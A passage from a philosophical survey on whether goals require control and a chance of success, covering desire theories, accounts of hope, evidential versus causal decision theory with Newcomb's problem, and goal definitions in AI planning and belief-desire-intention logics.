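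Strawson's limit doesn't affect the farmer, because she is already an agent and needs only a new belief to ring the bell for rain. Milligan therefore proposes a stricter limit for particular actions. Triggers can't include changes in what a person thinks is desirable, or in which acts she thinks would bring about the desired outcome. His example is Gandhi, who would presumably have tried to commit murders if he had come to believe that they were desirable and that the time was right. It would be absurd to conclude that Gandhi was disposed to mass murder. Likewise, Milligan thinks a person who would act if she believed it would help is not yet disposed to act, but is at most disposed to acquire that disposition.

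Milligan notes that some commentators regard this distinction as a quibble, and cites Smith's reply to Strawson, *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). He answers that moral judgement relies on it, because a person who is disposed to do terrible things is corrupt, but a person who could become so disposed is at worst weak.

The Gandhi example supports only part of the limit. Gandhi's values would have changed if he came to think murder desirable, but a new belief that the bell works would give the farmer something to do about rain without changing her attitude to it. Smith's theory doesn't require her to be disposed to ring bells in particular, only to do whatever she believes would bring rain. She could have that general disposition without ever acquiring a belief that triggers it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. So the reply that she would act if she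 could is reasonable for rain, though it doesn't show that wanting rain is nothing more than this disposition.

### Wanting something to happen without one's help

Other desires cannot be satisfied if the person acts on them. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, discusses a parent who wants her child to pass exams without help, and a candidate who wants a committee to choose him without his doing anything. He calls these desires "self-passive". They seem to contradict the principle that anyone who desires an outcome is disposed to act in ways she believes will bring it about. If the parent is disposed to act, she is apparently disposed to prevent what she wants. Yet parents often have this desire, and it is not unreasonable.

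Wall argues that such desires are not counterexamples once we look closely at what the person wants, when we would say that she wants it, and what the principle claims. The content of the desire might matter in the parent's case. She wants her daughter to pass *unaided*, so the principle implies that she is disposed to do what she thinks will lead to an unaided pass, which may mostly mean keeping out of the way. It doesn't imply that she is disposed to slip her daughter the answers, because that would not bring about an unaided pass.

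The measure of control from the general schema gives a similar result. Suppose the daughter has a probability of 0.6 of passing if her parent leaves her alone, and 0.95 if her parent gives her the answers. The probability of an *unaided* pass is then 0.6 if the parent does nothing and 0 if the parent gives her the answers. The parent's control over the desired outcome is 0.6, and the parent exercises all of it by holding back. The farmer, by contrast, has equally little effect on the weather whether acting or holding back.

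Schroeder has a harder version, in which someone wants a committee to decide in his favour *regardless of what he does*. Part of what he wants is to have no control over the verdict, and he isn't holding back in order to get it. Wall thinks that strengthened examples fail too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the reply that people have such dispositions but are usually too reasonable to act on them. An unreasonable candidate, for example, might scheme to change the committee's rules so that nothing he did afterwards could count against him. Even if Wall is right about all the human cases, his defence doesn't extend to the Watchers. They could never have interfered with anything, so they can't hold back as a parent can.

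### Desire as feeling, reward or need

Strawson explained desire in terms of feeling rather than action. His theory counts all four of the farmer's original desires as desires, because she is disposed to be pleased if they seem to have come true. He thought that a state of mind can be about something only if it involves consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. The theory can account for the Watchers, and for a student who misreads a proof and is thrilled for a minute to think that pi is rational. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Watchers refute the dispositional theory, but complains that Strawson hardly argues for his positive claims about wanting.

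The main difficulty for Strawson is that pleasure seems to be an effect of desire. The farmer is pleased when it rains because she wanted rain, and if her wanting *were* her being pleased, it couldn't also cause the pleasure. Strawson can reply that the desire is a standing disposition and the pleasure is its response to rain. But then the desire explains little, since citing it amounts to saying that rain pleased her because she is the sort of person whom rain pleases.

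Schroeder looked for desire in the brain's reward system, a network that releases the chemical dopamine. He and Morillo both think this system is the common cause of the actions and feelings we associate with desire. Morillo identifies its activity with pleasure. Schroeder thinks it causes pleasure but is a mechanism of unconscious learning, which strengthens some habits and connections over others according to what the creature treats as a reward. The evidence somewhat favours Schroeder, because rats that have lost their reward systems can still enjoy tastes. For him, to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning. *Desire's Own Reasons* gives the later version he developed with Nomy Arpaly, on which a person desires something when her reward system makes it a reward.

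Desire doesn't require control under this theory. If news of rain works as a reward in the farmer's brain, she desires rain, whether or not she could have brought it. Even a creature that can neither move nor feel can have desires, provided that it can represent things and learn from them in the right way. The encyclopedia describes the theory as the least plausible at first sight, since nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning. Schroeder answers that science often finds that a familiar thing has an unfamiliar nature, as it did with water, which people knew long before they knew any chemistry.

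*Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* offers another account, that to want something is to lack something one needs. On this account, a farmer with dry fields wants rain, whatever she is disposed to do about it. It is harder to see why a mathematician who wants pi to be rational would need it to be.

Maria Alvarez, in another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book, accepts that desires are dispositions, but not that they must be dispositions to act. A desire can also show itself in what a person says, or in thoughts and feelings such as looking forward to something. Alvarez adds that at least one of these must actually occur. We wouldn't say that a man desired a holiday if he never thought about holidays, never expected to enjoy one and never considered taking one. Her account fits both the farmer, who talks about rain and watches for it, and the Watchers, who have an inner life but no behaviour.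 It also explains why Anscombe's remark seems right. Trying to get something is the clearest sign that a person wants it, though there can be other signs when trying is pointless.

### Is hope a desire with a chance but no control?

A person can hope for something whether or not she can influence it, but she must think it has some chance of being true. If the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, the farmer would probably say that she *hopes* for rain, which she can't influence. While she is moving the hay, she hopes to have it in by dark, and that is also her goal. She can also hope for things in the past. If she never learned how her father died, she can hope that he felt no pain, even though the matter is already settled. She can't hope that he saw her run the farm, because she knows that he didn't.

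R. S. Downie and J. P. Day, writing in the 1960s, defended versions of what has become the standard account. To hope for an outcome *X* is to desire *X* while thinking it neither impossible nor certain:

$$\text{hope}(X) = \text{desire}(X) \text{ and } 0 < P(X) < 1$$

Here *P* is the probability that the person assigns to *X*. The account has a chance condition with the lowest possible threshold and no control condition. It therefore allows the farmer to hope for rain, dry hay and a lottery win. It also depends on using "desire" in the broad sense. In Döring and Eker's sense, the farmer doesn't desire rain, so they would have to define hope partly in terms of wishing.

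In "The Nature of Hope" (2009), Ariel Meirav objected that two people can desire an outcome equally and think it equally likely, yet only one of them hopes for it. His example was Andy and Red, the two prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Even if both long equally for freedom and think their chances equally tiny, Andy hopes to be free while Red despairs of it. Hope must therefore involve something more than desire and probability.

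People seem able to agree about the odds and still differ as the prisoners do, as when two members of a family hear the same prognosis from the same doctor. This casts doubt on one possible defense of the standard account, which is that the prisoners can't be so alike because Red must either want freedom less or privately rate his chances lower.

Meirav himself suggests that we hope for things that depend at least partly on something outside our control, such as nature, fate or God. A person hopes if she regards this external factor as good, and despairs if she doesn't. The dependence on an external factor explains why it would be odd for the farmer to say that she hopes to raise her arm, unless she has injured it. It also explains how getting the hay in can be both a goal and a hope, since her effort raises the probability to 0.9 and the rest depends on the tractor and the weather. It is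 less clear that she must regard the external factor as good, because a farmer who thinks the weather is completely indifferent to her can still hope for rain.

Philip Pettit had already proposed a different addition in "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004). He thinks that hope, in its fullest form, means acting as if the desired outcome were going to happen, or at least had a good chance of happening. He compares this to taking precautions, as when a cautious builder plans for a project to run over budget even though he thinks it probably won't. A hopeful person does the same with a good outcome, which keeps her from losing heart each time the evidence gets worse. Andy would then differ from Red in how he acts, although both would give the same odds.

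Pettit's proposal works best when the person hoping can do something. The farmer could act as if rain were coming and sow a crop that needs a lot of water, but she can hope for rain without taking that gamble. Similarly, a patient can hope for a cure and still write her will. The Watchers can't act as if anything were true, so they couldn't hope in Pettit's sense, yet a creature that spends its life longing for the clouds to part seems a very good candidate for hope. Pettit can accept some of these cases as hope in the thinner, standard sense, but then he again faces Meirav's question about the prisoners for anyone who can only wait.

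Adrienne Martin's account in *How We Hope* (2014) allows people to hope for things they can only wait for. Martin agrees that hope involves a desire and a probability between 0 and 1, but adds that the hopeful person regards the probability as high enough to permit treating the desire as a reason for hopeful thoughts, feelings and plans. Andy and Red agree that the chance of getting out is tiny, but Andy thinks it is enough to justify picturing life outside, while Red thinks it would be foolish to dwell on it. On this account, a Watcher could hope for sunshine if it could treat a chance of sunshine as a reason to look forward to it. Martin's account may require too much reflection in some cases, since a small child can hope for snow without any view about what the chances permit.

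Logicians have also defined hope, for use in artificial agents that reason about emotions. Carole Adam, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin (2009) translated a well-known psychological theory, by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, into a logic of belief, probability and desire. In their logic, an agent *i* hopes that *φ* under these conditions:

$$\text{Hope}_i\,\varphi = \text{Des}_i\,\varphi \wedge \text{Prob}_i\,\varphi \wedge \neg\text{Bel}_i\,\varphi$$

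The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula requires that the agent find *φ* desirable and think it more likely than not, without being certain of it. Like the standard account, it omits control, so it treats rain and dry hay alike. But it requires a probability above one half, while the standard account requires only a probability above zero. The farmer therefore can't hope to win the lottery, or hope for rain while she puts its probability at 0.3. If a new forecast raised her estimate to 0.6, she would begin to hope for rain.

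## How does decision theory separate good news from reasons to act?

A forecast that doubles the chance of rain is good news for a farmer, but it doesn't give her a way to make it rain. Decision theory studies how people should choose, given their beliefs and desires. It can measure how welcome a piece of news would be or how much good an action would do. The two measures usually rank a person's options in the same order. When they don't, philosophers disagree about which one the person should follow, and the answer affects whether a goal must be something the person can influence.

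### The desirability of rain

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated beliefs and desires as attitudes to the same things, namely propositions. A person can believe that it will rain, and she can also find rain more or less desirable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the desirability of a proposition *p* depends on the different ways in which *p* could be true:

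$$\text{Des}(p) = \sum_i \text{Des}(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the ways *p* could be true, and $P(p_i \mid p)$ is the probability of each, given *p*. Suppose that if it rains tomorrow, the probability of steady rain is 0.75 and the probability of a downpour is 0.25. Steady rain is worth 120 to the farmer, and a downpour is worth 40. The desirability of rain is then 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 40, or 100. If a dry day is worth 0 and the chance of rain is 0.3, her outlook for tomorrow is worth 30. Learning that it will rain would raise this to 100, so desirability measures how welcome the news would be.

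Desirability doesn't measure how likely the news is. Rain would still have a desirability of 100 if its chance were one in a thousand, and a lottery win is highly desirable however unlikely it is. Jeffrey excludes only propositions to which the agent gives a probability of zero, because they leave no worlds to average over. The farmer's wish that her father had seen the farm therefore gets no desirability value, although she may want this more than rain. The theory thus has a minimal chance condition, but it applies to preferences in general, not only to goals.

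Jeffrey's formula has no control condition. For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition the agent can make true, but the formula treats "I move the hay" exactly as it treats "it rains". The encyclopedia suggests this may be a weakness, since the farmer seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective.

Leonard Savage's earlier theory, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), separates the weather from the farmer's acts. A state is a feature of the world that the agent can't control, such as whether it rains. An outcome is something she cares about, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. She ranks acts by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states. In Thoma's example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat, whether the boat is seaworthy is a state, and life on a storm-damaged boat is an outcome.

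Savage's agent chooses among acts, never between rain and sunshine, which looks like a control condition. However, his theory requires her to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could carry out, such as the encyclopedia's example of an act that leads to a "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains. The theory also needs states whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent does. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't treat her life span as a state, since smoking would shorten it. Whoever sets up the decision problem must therefore know what the agent can influence before the theory can evaluate her options.

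### Taking a painkiller to bring rain

Evidential decision theory applies Jeffrey's idea to choice, so that the best act is the one whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. For an option *a* with possible outcomes $O_1$, $O_2$ and so on, their formulas for expected utility are:

$$EU_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_i U(O_i)\,P(O_i \mid a)$$

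$$EU_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_i U(O_i)\,P_a(O_i)$$

The evidential formula uses the probability of an outcome given the news that the agent does *a*, while the causal formula, like the general schema, uses $P_a$.

Suppose that the farmer's knee aches on a quarter of days, and she takes a painkiller on exactly those days. Damp air causes both the ache and the rain, so rain follows with a probability of 0.6 when her knee has ached and 0.2 when it hasn't. Her overall chance of rain is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, which is again 0.3. Rain is worth 100, and we can ignore the pill's cost and its effect on her knee for now.

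If she doesn't yet know what sort of day it is, the evidential expected utility is 60 for taking the pill and 20 for not taking it. The causal formula gives 30 for both. One way to calculate this, from Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, is to average over hypotheses about the things an agent can't influence. There is a 0.25 chance that the air is damp, in which case her expected utility is 0.6 × 100 = 60 with or without the pill. There is a 0.75 chance that it isn't, in which case her expected utility is 0.2 × 100 = 20 either way. The weighted average is (0.25 × 60) + (0.75 × 20) = 30.

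If taking the pill lowers the payoff by a small amount, say 5, the two theories recommend different acts. The evidential formula gives 55 for taking the pill and 20 for leaving it in the box, while the causal formula gives 25 for taking it and 30 for leaving it. Swallowing a painkiller for the sake of rain would be strange, so this looks like a serious objection to the evidential theory.

Its defenders reply that the farmer usually knows whether her knee hurts. Once she feels the ache, she already has the good news that rain is more likely, and taking the pill adds no further evidence. The probability of rain is 0.6 whether she takes the pill or not. If she feels no ache, it is 0.2 either way. Under both formulas, the decision then depends only on the pill's cost and its effect on her knee. But the reply works only if she thinks she might depart from her habit. If she were certain to take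 a pill whenever her knee ached, the probability of rain given an ache and no pill would be undefined.

Philosophers call this the "tickle defence" because it relies on a feeling that the agent can notice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, applies it to a theory that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone who believed this theory might expect smoking to do her no harm. Yet smoking would still be evidence that she had the gene, so by the textbook's calculation, the evidential formula could favour stopping. According to the defence, her craving is already evidence of the gene, and smoking provides no more.

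Ellery Eells developed a more general version in the early 1980s. If an agent's beliefs and desires cause her choice, and she knows what they are, she shouldn't learn anything further from her choice about what caused them. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose in accordance with them. For example, damp air might make the farmer reach for her pills before she notices any ache. Finding the packet in her hand would then be evidence of rain, and the evidential theory would again recommend taking a pill.

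### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case that is harder to explain away. He credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the textbook's version, a transparent box contains £1,000 and a blue box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the blue box alone or both boxes. Last night a demon scanned her brain and predicted her choice. If it predicted she would take only the blue box, it put the million inside, and otherwise it left the box empty. The demon's past predictions have almost always been right.

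Suppose that she is 95 per cent confident in the prediction and cares only about money. The evidential expected utilities are:

$$EU(\text{blue box}) = 0.95 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 950{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{both}) = 0.05 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 51{,}000$$

According to the causal theory, she should take both boxes. Let *q* be her probability that the million is already in the blue box. Her choice can't change what is there, so taking only the blue box is worth £1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth £1,000 more whatever *q* is.

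People who favour taking one box point out that those who do nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that people in business class are generally richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. They also imagine a friend who can see inside the blue box. Whatever she sees, she would advise taking both, and it seems odd to reject advice you know a better-informed friend would give.

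The evidential theory can even recommend paying not to know what the boxes contain. If the demon were going to reveal the contents before the choice, the chooser could expect to take both boxes whatever she saw. The demon would probably have predicted this, so she could expect only about £51,000. If she paid £100,000 to keep the contents hidden, she could take the blue box alone and expect £850,000 after the payment.

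Eells thought his defence applied here too, so that an evidential reasoner who knew her own mind would take both boxes. But Paul Horwich objected that she might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Simon Huttegger has developed a related way of reconciling the theories, but notes that they can still disagree if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does, as someone who has scanned her brain might well do.

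The same problem can arise without a demon. Suppose that two prisoners can't communicate, and that each faces five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. If one of them is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does, her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses. She should therefore stay silent according to the evidential theory, but confess according to the causal theory, because confessing shortens her own sentence whatever her partner does.

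Neither theory is generally accepted. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that people's intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the dispute. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory, but that some of Arif Ahmed's examples support the evidential one. He proposes a third account, based on how likely a good outcome is in worlds that match the actual world in every fact the decision doesn't affect.

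### Can an outcome be a goal if an act only signals it?

Horwich frames the dispute as one about motives, asking whether people should act only for the sake of what they might bring about or whether it is enough that an act correlates with something desirable. Neither formula defines a goal, but each suggests a way to measure control. The general schema uses the causal measure. The evidential measure replaces the probabilities in that schema with probabilities conditional on learning that each act is performed.

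| Outcome | Evidential measure | Causal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, before the farmer notices whether her knee aches | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rain, once she has noticed | 0 | 0 |
| A million in the blue box | 0.9 | 0 |

On the causal measure, neither rain nor a full blue box can be a goal. The person choosing between the boxes can only hope that the million is there, and she can affect only whether she gets the extra £1,000. On the evidential measure, her goal in taking one box can be that it contains a million. A defender of one-boxing might describe her choice that way, though it means she can aim at something the demon settled last night.

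The farmer's case makes the evidential measure look less attractive. On that measure, rain passes the control condition before she notices the ache in her knee and fails it afterwards, though she wants rain just as much and can do just as little about it. Someone who bases goals on the agent's beliefs might reply that learning often changes what a person can aim at. If the farmer learned that her tarpaulins had burned, for example, she would give up covering the hay. But she would then have learned that she can't do something she thought she could. She learns nothing of that kind from the ache, unless she thought that painkillers brought rain.

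Timing also matters to the causal measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise in which a rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by becoming disposed to take one box, since this would cause the demon to predict that she will. Before the scan, she has some control over whether the blue box will contain a million, so getting it filled can be her goal. This can't be her goal after the scan, even on a theory that approves of her preparations.

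### Does a decision-maker need goals at all?

Once a person has probabilities and utilities, it isn't obvious what goals add. Suppose dry hay is worth 200 to the farmer, rain on her pasture is worth 100, and these values add up. If she works at covering the hay, her expected utility is 0.9 × 200 + 0.3 × 100, or 210. If she doesn't, it is 0.05 × 200 + 0.3 × 100, or 40. Rain contributes 30 to both totals, so it doesn't affect which is larger. If a lottery win is worth 1,000,000, a ticket with one chance in ten million adds only 0.1, so she shouldn't buy one that costs 2.

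These calculations account for both conditions without a separate rule. They leave out the value of anything that no option affects and give improbable outcomes little weight. Whether a fixed threshold could improve on that is a separate question. The calculations also allow events outside the agent's control to matter to her decision. The farmer can't aim at rain, but if it would ruin uncovered hay, she should consider its probability when she decides whether to move the hay.

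Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, accept that a general decision-theoretic agent "has no explicit goals". They are concerned with how such an agent could find a good plan. A program that has only a ranking of complete outcomes may have to construct two whole plans, work out everything each might lead to, discard the worse one and start again. It can't tell whether a half-built plan is making progress. If it has the goal of getting the hay under cover, it can look for actions that would achieve this, such as driving the loaded trailer into the barn, and then work out what those actions require. The planner can also use the goal to decide what is relevant and when to stop planning.

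Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, note that there are too many possible outcomes for anyone to enter a full ranking directly into a planning system. Just twenty yes-or-no facts about the farm would give more than a million combinations. Chance and control conditions can save effort here, because a planner that sets aside the rain and the lottery at the start has fewer plans to compare, although it may sometimes discard something worth considering.

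Goals are a crude substitute for utilities, however. Haddawy and Hanks show that choosing the plan most likely to achieve a goal always maximises expected utility only if the agent values all successful outcomes equally and all failed outcomes equally. A farmer who valued outcomes this way would use a whole tank of diesel to raise her chance of success with the hay from 0.90 to 0.91. Haddawy and Hanks therefore add deadlines, partial success and the cost of resources to the goal. In their example of partial success, an agent sent to fetch three library books should bring two if someone has borrowed the third.

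### Goals as preferences, other things equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, had already tried to define goals in terms of preferences. The difficulty is that a person with a goal needn't prefer every outcome in which she achieves it. A hungry monkey may want bananas, but would rather go without them than get them and break its neck on a peel. Wellman and Doyle therefore compare only outcomes that match in all other respects. If *β* stands for everything apart from *γ*, their condition is:

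$$\gamma \text{ is a goal if } (\gamma, \beta) \succsim (\neg\gamma, \beta) \text{ for every possible } \beta$$

The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as", and ¬γ means that *γ* is false. For a "strict" goal, the agent must also prefer *γ* in at least one comparison, which excludes things that never matter to her.

Whether something is a goal can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In Wellman and Doyle's example, someone prefers wearing a raincoat when she is out in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. Wearing the raincoat isn't a goal if the comparisons include both situations. It could be a conditional goal for when she is out in the rain, or she could have the deeper goal of staying dry. The farmer, too, may prefer rain when her hay is in the barn but not when it is still in the field.

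The definition also casts doubt on the usual practice of breaking goals into smaller ones. Suppose the farmer wants to cut the hay and empty the barn to make room for it. She prefers doing both jobs to doing neither, but she would rather do neither than leave cut hay to rot in the field or put her machinery out in the wet for nothing. Neither job is therefore a goal by itself.

On this definition, achieving a goal doesn't always raise expected utility either, because other things may not stay equal. A farmer might prefer having the hay under cover and still be worse off for covering it, if the work made her miss a vet's visit to a sick cow.

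The definition doesn't require that an agent control its goals. Once the hay is in, the farmer may prefer rain to a dry day, other things equal, and rain then satisfies the definition. Wellman and Doyle say that outcomes must distinguish the consequences that an agent cares about and may affect, so a designer could leave rain out of the description. But that requirement restricts which facts the model includes, not which of those facts are goals. One of their examples of a goal is a dog's having no fleas, and they don't mention whether its owner can do anything about them.

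In a companion paper, *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) apply the same condition to "a goal or desire", so the condition does not distinguish between them. Both papers note that goals in planning systems express that something is desirable and usually some commitment to pursuing it, but both analyse only desirability. Defining goals that an agent could pursue requires adding something about the agent's abilities, as Boutilier does in deriving goals without exact numbers.

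### How likely am I to do what I am deciding whether to do?

The evidential formula depends on probabilities for the agent's own acts, because the probability of rain given that the farmer takes a pill is the probability of both divided by the probability that she takes one. Isaac Levi thought that nobody can assign a probability to her own act while deciding whether to do it, since "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn defended a similar restriction.

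Betting shows why this might be right. A person's willingness to bet is a standard measure of how probable she thinks something is. But if a neighbour offers the farmer a bet on whether she will move the hay herself, she can accept and then move it. The bet would give her a new reason to move the hay, so her accepting it wouldn't reveal what she had previously expected to do.

James Joyce replies that this is a problem with the measurement. A thermometer can warm or cool the liquid it is in, but the liquid still had a temperature beforehand. He thinks a deliberating person may assign probabilities to her options, though causal theory doesn't need them. He also holds that someone who regards herself as free needn't base her beliefs about her own acts on her past record. A farmer who has put off mending a gate nine times out of ten can decide to mend it today without first concluding that she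 probably won't.

For goals, the main consequence is that a chance condition shouldn't use the probability that the agent will choose a particular option. If it did, a threshold of 0.2 could rule out mending the gate as a goal for the farmer merely because she had so often put it off. The general schema avoids this by using the probability an outcome would have if she took each option. Supposing that she mends the gate, the probability that she mends it is 1, so anything she can do at will passes the chance condition, even if Levi is right.

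Acts that an agent can't perform yet are different from those she can perform now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes options that an agent can adopt immediately from a sequence of choices that she has to make at different times. Bratman's absent-minded cyclist can't stop at the bookstore while he is still at his desk. He can reasonably ask how likely he is to remember to stop, and a chance condition could use that probability.

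Even so, probabilities for one's own options can affect the chance of an outcome indirectly. In the decision theorists' story "Death in Damascus", a man learns that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him there. The prediction has a 0.95 chance of being right. If the man is sure that he will go to Aleppo, he should think that Death is probably there, so staying in Damascus would give him a 0.95 chance of surviving. But once he decides to stay, he should expect Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. If he thinks he is equally likely to choose either city, each gives him a 0.5 chance of surviving.

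With causal probabilities, then, his best chance of survival is never below 0.5, which meets a threshold of 0.1. With evidential probabilities, it is 0.05 in either city, which is below the threshold. The evidential figure is a better guide to whether he will live, but if we use it to determine his goals, we have to say that he is no longer trying to survive when he buys a horse and rides for Aleppo.

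## How do logics of belief, desire and intention define a goal?

Decision theory needs numbers for how likely and how good each outcome is. Around 1990, computer scientists began to describe artificial agents without such numbers, using logics that represent only what an agent believes, wants and intends. These belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics draw heavily on Bratman's work on planning. Their designers had to define a goal precisely enough to prove theorems about it, so it is fairly easy to check what each definition counts as a goal.

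### Beliefs and goals as sets of worlds

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of belief, goals, action and time. In this logic, a possible world is a single line of events running through the past and future. An agent's *belief worlds* are the worlds consistent with its beliefs, and it believes whatever is true in all of them. The agent also has a set of *goal worlds*, and its goals are whatever is true in all of those.

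Suppose the farmer is unsure whether the hay will be in by dark and whether it will rain tomorrow. An almanac predicts an eclipse of the sun tomorrow morning, and she has no doubt that it is right. Four kinds of world fit her beliefs:

| Belief world | Hay in by dark | Rain tomorrow | Eclipse tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

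If her goal worlds are 1 and 2, getting the hay in is a goal because it happens in both, but rain isn't a goal because it doesn't rain in world 2.

Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be a belief world, a constraint known as *realism*. If the agent has at least one goal world, realism is a chance condition with the lowest possible threshold. The farmer can't have the goal that her father see her run the farm, because he doesn't see it in any of the four worlds. Winning the lottery can be a goal if she wins in at least one of her belief worlds.

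Realism puts no condition on influence, however. If the farmer's only goal world is world 1, she has rain as a goal too.

### Achievement goals and persistent goals

These definitions also make goals of things that are already so. The farmer believes that her house is standing, so it is standing in all her goal worlds. Cohen and Levesque therefore defined an *achievement goal*, which the agent must believe is not yet true. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give this definition in a slightly simplified form:

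$$\text{AGoal}\,\varphi = \text{Goal}\,F\varphi \wedge \text{Bel}\,\neg\varphi$$

Here *Fφ* means that *φ* will be true at some time. Getting the hay in is an achievement goal for the farmer if she believes the hay is still out and, in all her goal worlds, it eventually gets in.

A *persistent goal* is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded or that it never will:

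$$\text{PGoal}\,\varphi = \text{AGoal}\,\varphi \wedge \big(\text{AGoal}\,\varphi \;\,U\;\, (\text{Bel}\,\varphi \vee \text{Bel}\,G\neg\varphi)\big)$$

*U* means "until", ∨ means "or", and *G¬φ* means that *φ* will be false from now on. Under this rule, low odds of success are never a reason to drop a goal. Cohen and Levesque's full definition also lets the agent drop a goal for some other specified reason. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a student comes home late without his key and plans to climb the wall of his dormitory. Then another student arrives and opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but he no longer has a reason to.

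Herzig and Longin noticed that an agent could be stuck with a goal that it will never know it has achieved. For example, a general sends a message and believes he will never find out whether it arrived. To avoid this, they proposed that the agent's goal should be to *believe* that *φ* is true, which the general can't expect to do. But this seems to exclude some ordinary goals. When a woman leaves her house to her children in her will, her goal is for them to own it, though she won't be alive to believe that they do.

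*Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007) also addresses the possibility that an agent may need to resume a goal it has dropped. If the farmer gave up on the hay because she heard that her tarpaulins had burned, then found that the fire was in someone else's barn, she should go back to moving the hay.

### The expected eclipse

The farmer has no particular interest in tomorrow's eclipse and can do nothing about it. Cohen and Levesque's definitions nevertheless make it one of her achievement goals. If *e* stands for "there is an eclipse", the derivation is short:

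1. She believes that there will be an eclipse: Bel *Fe*.
2. All her goal worlds are belief worlds, so there will be an eclipse in all of them: Goal *Fe*.
3. She believes that there is no eclipse now: Bel ¬*e*.
4. Therefore the eclipse is an achievement goal: AGoal *e*.

The second step is an instance of a general principle that whatever an agent believes is also one of its goals. Meyer and colleagues call this "somewhat counterintuitive".

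The eclipse is also a persistent goal if the farmer keeps trusting the almanac until she sees the sky darken. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention adds what looks like a control condition. In the simplified version, an agent intends *φ* if *φ* is a persistent goal and the agent believes that it will at some time perform an action after which *φ* is true. But the formula doesn't require the action to cause *φ*. If the farmer expects to be drinking tea when the eclipse begins, she believes that she will take a sip after which there is an eclipse, so by this definition she intends the eclipse.

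A defender could reasonably say that the goal worlds represent what the agent chooses, and that "goal" is a misleading name for this. Cohen and Levesque's title calls it choice, and Meyer and colleagues rename the operator "preference", reading it as what the agent *chooses* to be true. If every future she thinks possible contains an eclipse, she has to choose one that does. But this reading doesn't explain how to tell a goal from a fact that the agent merely accepts, and the eclipse still counts as a goal under the achievement and persistence conditions.

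A definition of a goal cannot simply exclude everything the agent is sure will happen. The AI researcher Drew McDermott described a problem in 1982 that shows why. A girl called Little Nell is in mortal danger, and someone intends to rescue her. He is confident that his plan will work, so he believes she will be safe. He therefore concludes that he can drop his intention to rescue her.

Nell's safety is as certain to the rescuer as the eclipse is to the farmer, but Nell will die if the rescuer walks away, while the eclipse will happen whatever the farmer does. In the general schema's terms, the rescuer has almost complete control over Nell's safety, and the farmer has none over the eclipse. But each of the rescuer's belief worlds is a single line of events in which he saves Nell, so none of them shows what would happen if he did something else.

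### Strong and weak realism

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, replaced these lines with trees that branch towards the future. Each tree represents one way the world might be, as far as the agent knows, and its branches represent the choices open to the agent. They compare this to a decision tree, where the options at a decision point become branches of one world and the possible results of chance become separate worlds. An outcome is *optional* if at least one path through a tree leads to it, and *inevitable* if every path does.

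The rescuer can now believe that Nell will be safe on some paths and not on others. Knowing that he has a way to save her gives him no reason to stop trying.

Rao and Georgeff also replaced realism with *strong realism*. Strong realism requires that every belief world have a goal world that is a *sub-world* of it, meaning the same tree, possibly with some branches cut off. The farmer's goal worlds might keep only the branches on which she moves the hay. If every path in her goal worlds leads to dry hay, she must believe she has an option that leads to dry hay.

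The agent can also have goal worlds that don't correspond to any belief world. Rao and Georgeff use these to keep inevitable facts from becoming goals. The farmer's belief worlds have an eclipse on every path, and so do their sub-worlds. But if she also has a goal world with no eclipse, the eclipse isn't true in all her goal worlds, so it isn't a goal. They prove that an agent can likewise believe that the earth will always be round without having this as a goal.

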